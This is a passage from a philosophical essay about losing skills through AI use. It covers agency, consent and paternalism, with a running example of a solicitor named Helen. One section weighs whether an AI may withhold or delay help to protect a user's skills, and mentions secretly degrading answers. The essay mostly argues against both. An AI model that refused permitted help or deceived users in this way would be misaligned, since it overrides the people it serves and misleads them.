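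Refusing AI can also cause irreversible harm. If a woman's cancer goes undetected this year, finding it next year may be too late. Option value is therefore much more often a reason to keep some unaided practice while using AI than a reason to delay using it.

### When no exchange rate exists

The worked example valued a unit of skill at 0.5, which assumes Helen can say how many contracts her ability to read them is worth. She may not have a number in mind, and there may not be one. Joseph Raz argued that some pairs of goods are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equally good.

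He offered a test of whether two options are equally good. Suppose Helen can't say whether keeping her skill or having her evenings free would be better. If the two were exactly equal, adding £50 a year to one would make it the better choice. If she still can't decide, they were not equal. She may not have thought hard enough, but people can agonise over such choices for years without working out how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

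The arithmetic is still useful, because Helen can work out how much she would have to value her skill for its loss to outweigh the benefits of AI. If her skill would last for twenty years and her discount rate is 5 per cent, using AI is worthwhile unless she values each unit of lost skill at more than about 0.41 a year for its own sake. She may be sure that her figure is far below or far above 0.41 without knowing what it is. The method fails to settle her decision only if 0.41 falls within the range she finds reasonable, and then choosing a more precise figure would only hide her uncertainty.

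### Judging by whose preferences

The help may also change Helen's values. Suppose her skill will hold for fifteen years and her discount rate is 5 per cent, so r times T is 0.75. If she values her skill at 0.5 a unit before she starts, she needs more than 1.06, and AI is not worth using. But after some years with AI, she may no longer care about reading contracts. She then needs only 0.64, so the same history looks worthwhile to her.

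As with Bob and the conspiracy theories, we can't safely decide the matter by her earlier view alone or her later view alone. People sometimes give up an ambition and feel relieved, and they are not always fooling themselves.

Helen's later view seems more trustworthy if she has experienced both ways of working and could still change her mind. She could do without the system for a month every year or two and then reconsider. That would be a fairer test than asking her on a busy workday, though she might feel clumsy all month and go back to AI before she had recovered enough skill to enjoy working without it.

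### Three ways to decide

Even if Helen knew all the facts, she would still need a rule for combining them. Suppose, again only for illustration, that she can score her choices like this.

| Helen's choice | Other benefits | Agency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over everything | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Hand over most tasks but keep the important decisions | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Use no AI | 2 | 7 | 9 |

If she picks the highest total, she hands over everything. If she insists on at least 5 for agency and then picks the highest total, she keeps the important decisions. If agency has strict priority, so that no other benefit can make up for losing any of it, she uses no AI.

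Adding benefits and losses into a single total works well for ordinary losses. A large benefit to patients can outweigh a small loss of skill among doctors, and a solicitor's weaker knowledge of leases counts as only a minor loss. However, this method needs a common scale, and it would let enough convenience outweigh the loss of Helen's final say in how she lives. When the total covers many people, a tiny saving for each of a million customers could outweigh the ruin of a few hundred careers.

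Strict priority prevents this, but with absurd results. If one choice gives even slightly more agency than another, their other benefits never count, so Helen would have to refuse a painless cure for arthritis if it made her a little more dependent on her doctor. A defender could answer that the cure would increase her agency overall by letting her do far more. That is often true, but the defender is then adding up gains and losses of agency, so the problem of the single total recurs within agency itself. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls gave basic liberties this kind of priority over economic gains, but only in societies with reasonably favourable conditions and only for a short list of liberties.

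A protected minimum avoids the worst results of both rules, but someone has to decide where to set it. If a score of 5 is acceptable, 4.9 is hardly a disaster, yet the rule treats the two quite differently. The rule would also have to allow for emergencies, since an unconscious patient needs others to decide for her. Nobody can guarantee that Helen will never fall below the minimum, so in practice the rule can only require that the risk be small.

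These are reasons to limit the protected minimum to a few things that people plainly need in order to run their own lives. Helen should be able to leave the system, understand the main decisions about her life, and overrule those the system makes. She can trade her skill at reading leases for other things, except to the extent that she needs it to protect that minimum. For someone in great hardship, AI may lift them above the minimum, in which case the rule is a reason to provide it.

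### What consent can settle

If Helen understands what she may lose and still wants the help, that is a strong reason to respect her choice. The skill is hers, and she may care more about having her evenings free. But she can agree to have the system read one contract without agreeing to lose her own ability to read them. Meaningful consent would have to cover her regular use of the system, and she would need to renew it from time to time, because both the system and her reasons for using it will change.

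Consent also requires a choice, and an employee whose targets assume that she uses AI all day has not freely accepted the loss of her skill just by staying in her job. Caosun and Aral suggest that firms tie managers' bonuses to how their workers' skills develop over several years. That would help, and so would letting workers refuse some uses of AI without being punished.

Helen can't consent for people outside the bargain, such as the trainees her firm no longer hires. She can decide some things for her son, but only because she is supposed to look after his interests, which include being able to choose a career that needs algebra.

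There may even be limits on what Helen can agree to for herself. Mill thought a person could not validly sell herself into slavery, because she would be using her freedom to give up all future freedom. Letting a system make nearly every decision isn't slavery if Helen can start making them again tomorrow. Agreeing never to do so would be much closer to slavery, and a protected minimum would rule out such an agreement.

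### Whether an AI may withhold help

Liu and colleagues compare a chatbot to someone who helps a student write code. The student keeps coming back with new problems, and the helper realises that the student is learning only to rely on the help. A good mentor would then stop handing over solutions. Liu and colleagues think AI systems should likewise aim to support people's long-term ability and autonomy, not just help in the moment.

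But a mentor's student has asked to be taught. If Helen wants a contract by five o'clock and her system makes her attempt it first, it is being paternalistic, because it overrides her wishes for her own good. Even among people who want to learn, most want to stay in charge. *Learner and Instructor Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools* (2025) surveyed 172 people about who should control the type of help a programming tutor gives. About 23 per cent wanted full control, 53 per cent wanted to be mainly in control, 20 per cent would leave it mainly to the AI, and 4 per cent would leave it entirely to the AI.

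In *On Liberty*, Mill argues that a passer-by may pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the man knows that the bridge is dangerous and wants to risk it, others should only warn him. An AI system nearly always has time to warn someone who is losing a skill, because the loss takes years. It can tell Helen that she hasn't read a contract herself since March, and ask whether she minds.

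If Helen has asked to read every fifth contract first, the system is doing what she wants when it holds back. The choice is harder if she is tired one night and tells it to forget the arrangement. She could have said beforehand what should happen, perhaps that she must wait until morning to cancel. Without such an instruction, the system should remind her of the arrangement and then do as she says.

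Small obstacles are a milder form of paternalism, and Aouad and colleagues recommend them as a way to keep people making an effort. Their benefits may be modest. In Wu and colleagues' puzzle experiment, people who had been charged more for each hint later solved puzzles alone in about 87 seconds on average, compared with 112 seconds for people charged less, with no difference in accuracy. Saving 25 seconds might justify a small charge that users know about and can turn off, but hardly a refusal to help. Secretly giving people worse answers to make them think harder would be deception, so Helen's truthful system could not do it.

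Employers and teachers have more reason to limit AI help, because they answer for other people's safety or education, and they can often do so without making anyone else worse off. Singh and colleagues mention workplaces that make people handle a minimum number of cases before they get AI, or commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. The oil company Shell requires staff early in their careers to frame a problem themselves first. If a radiologist records her own reading before seeing the AI's, she keeps in practice and the patient still benefits from both. This takes up some of the time that AI would have saved, but a hospital can see that loss and decide whether to accept it.
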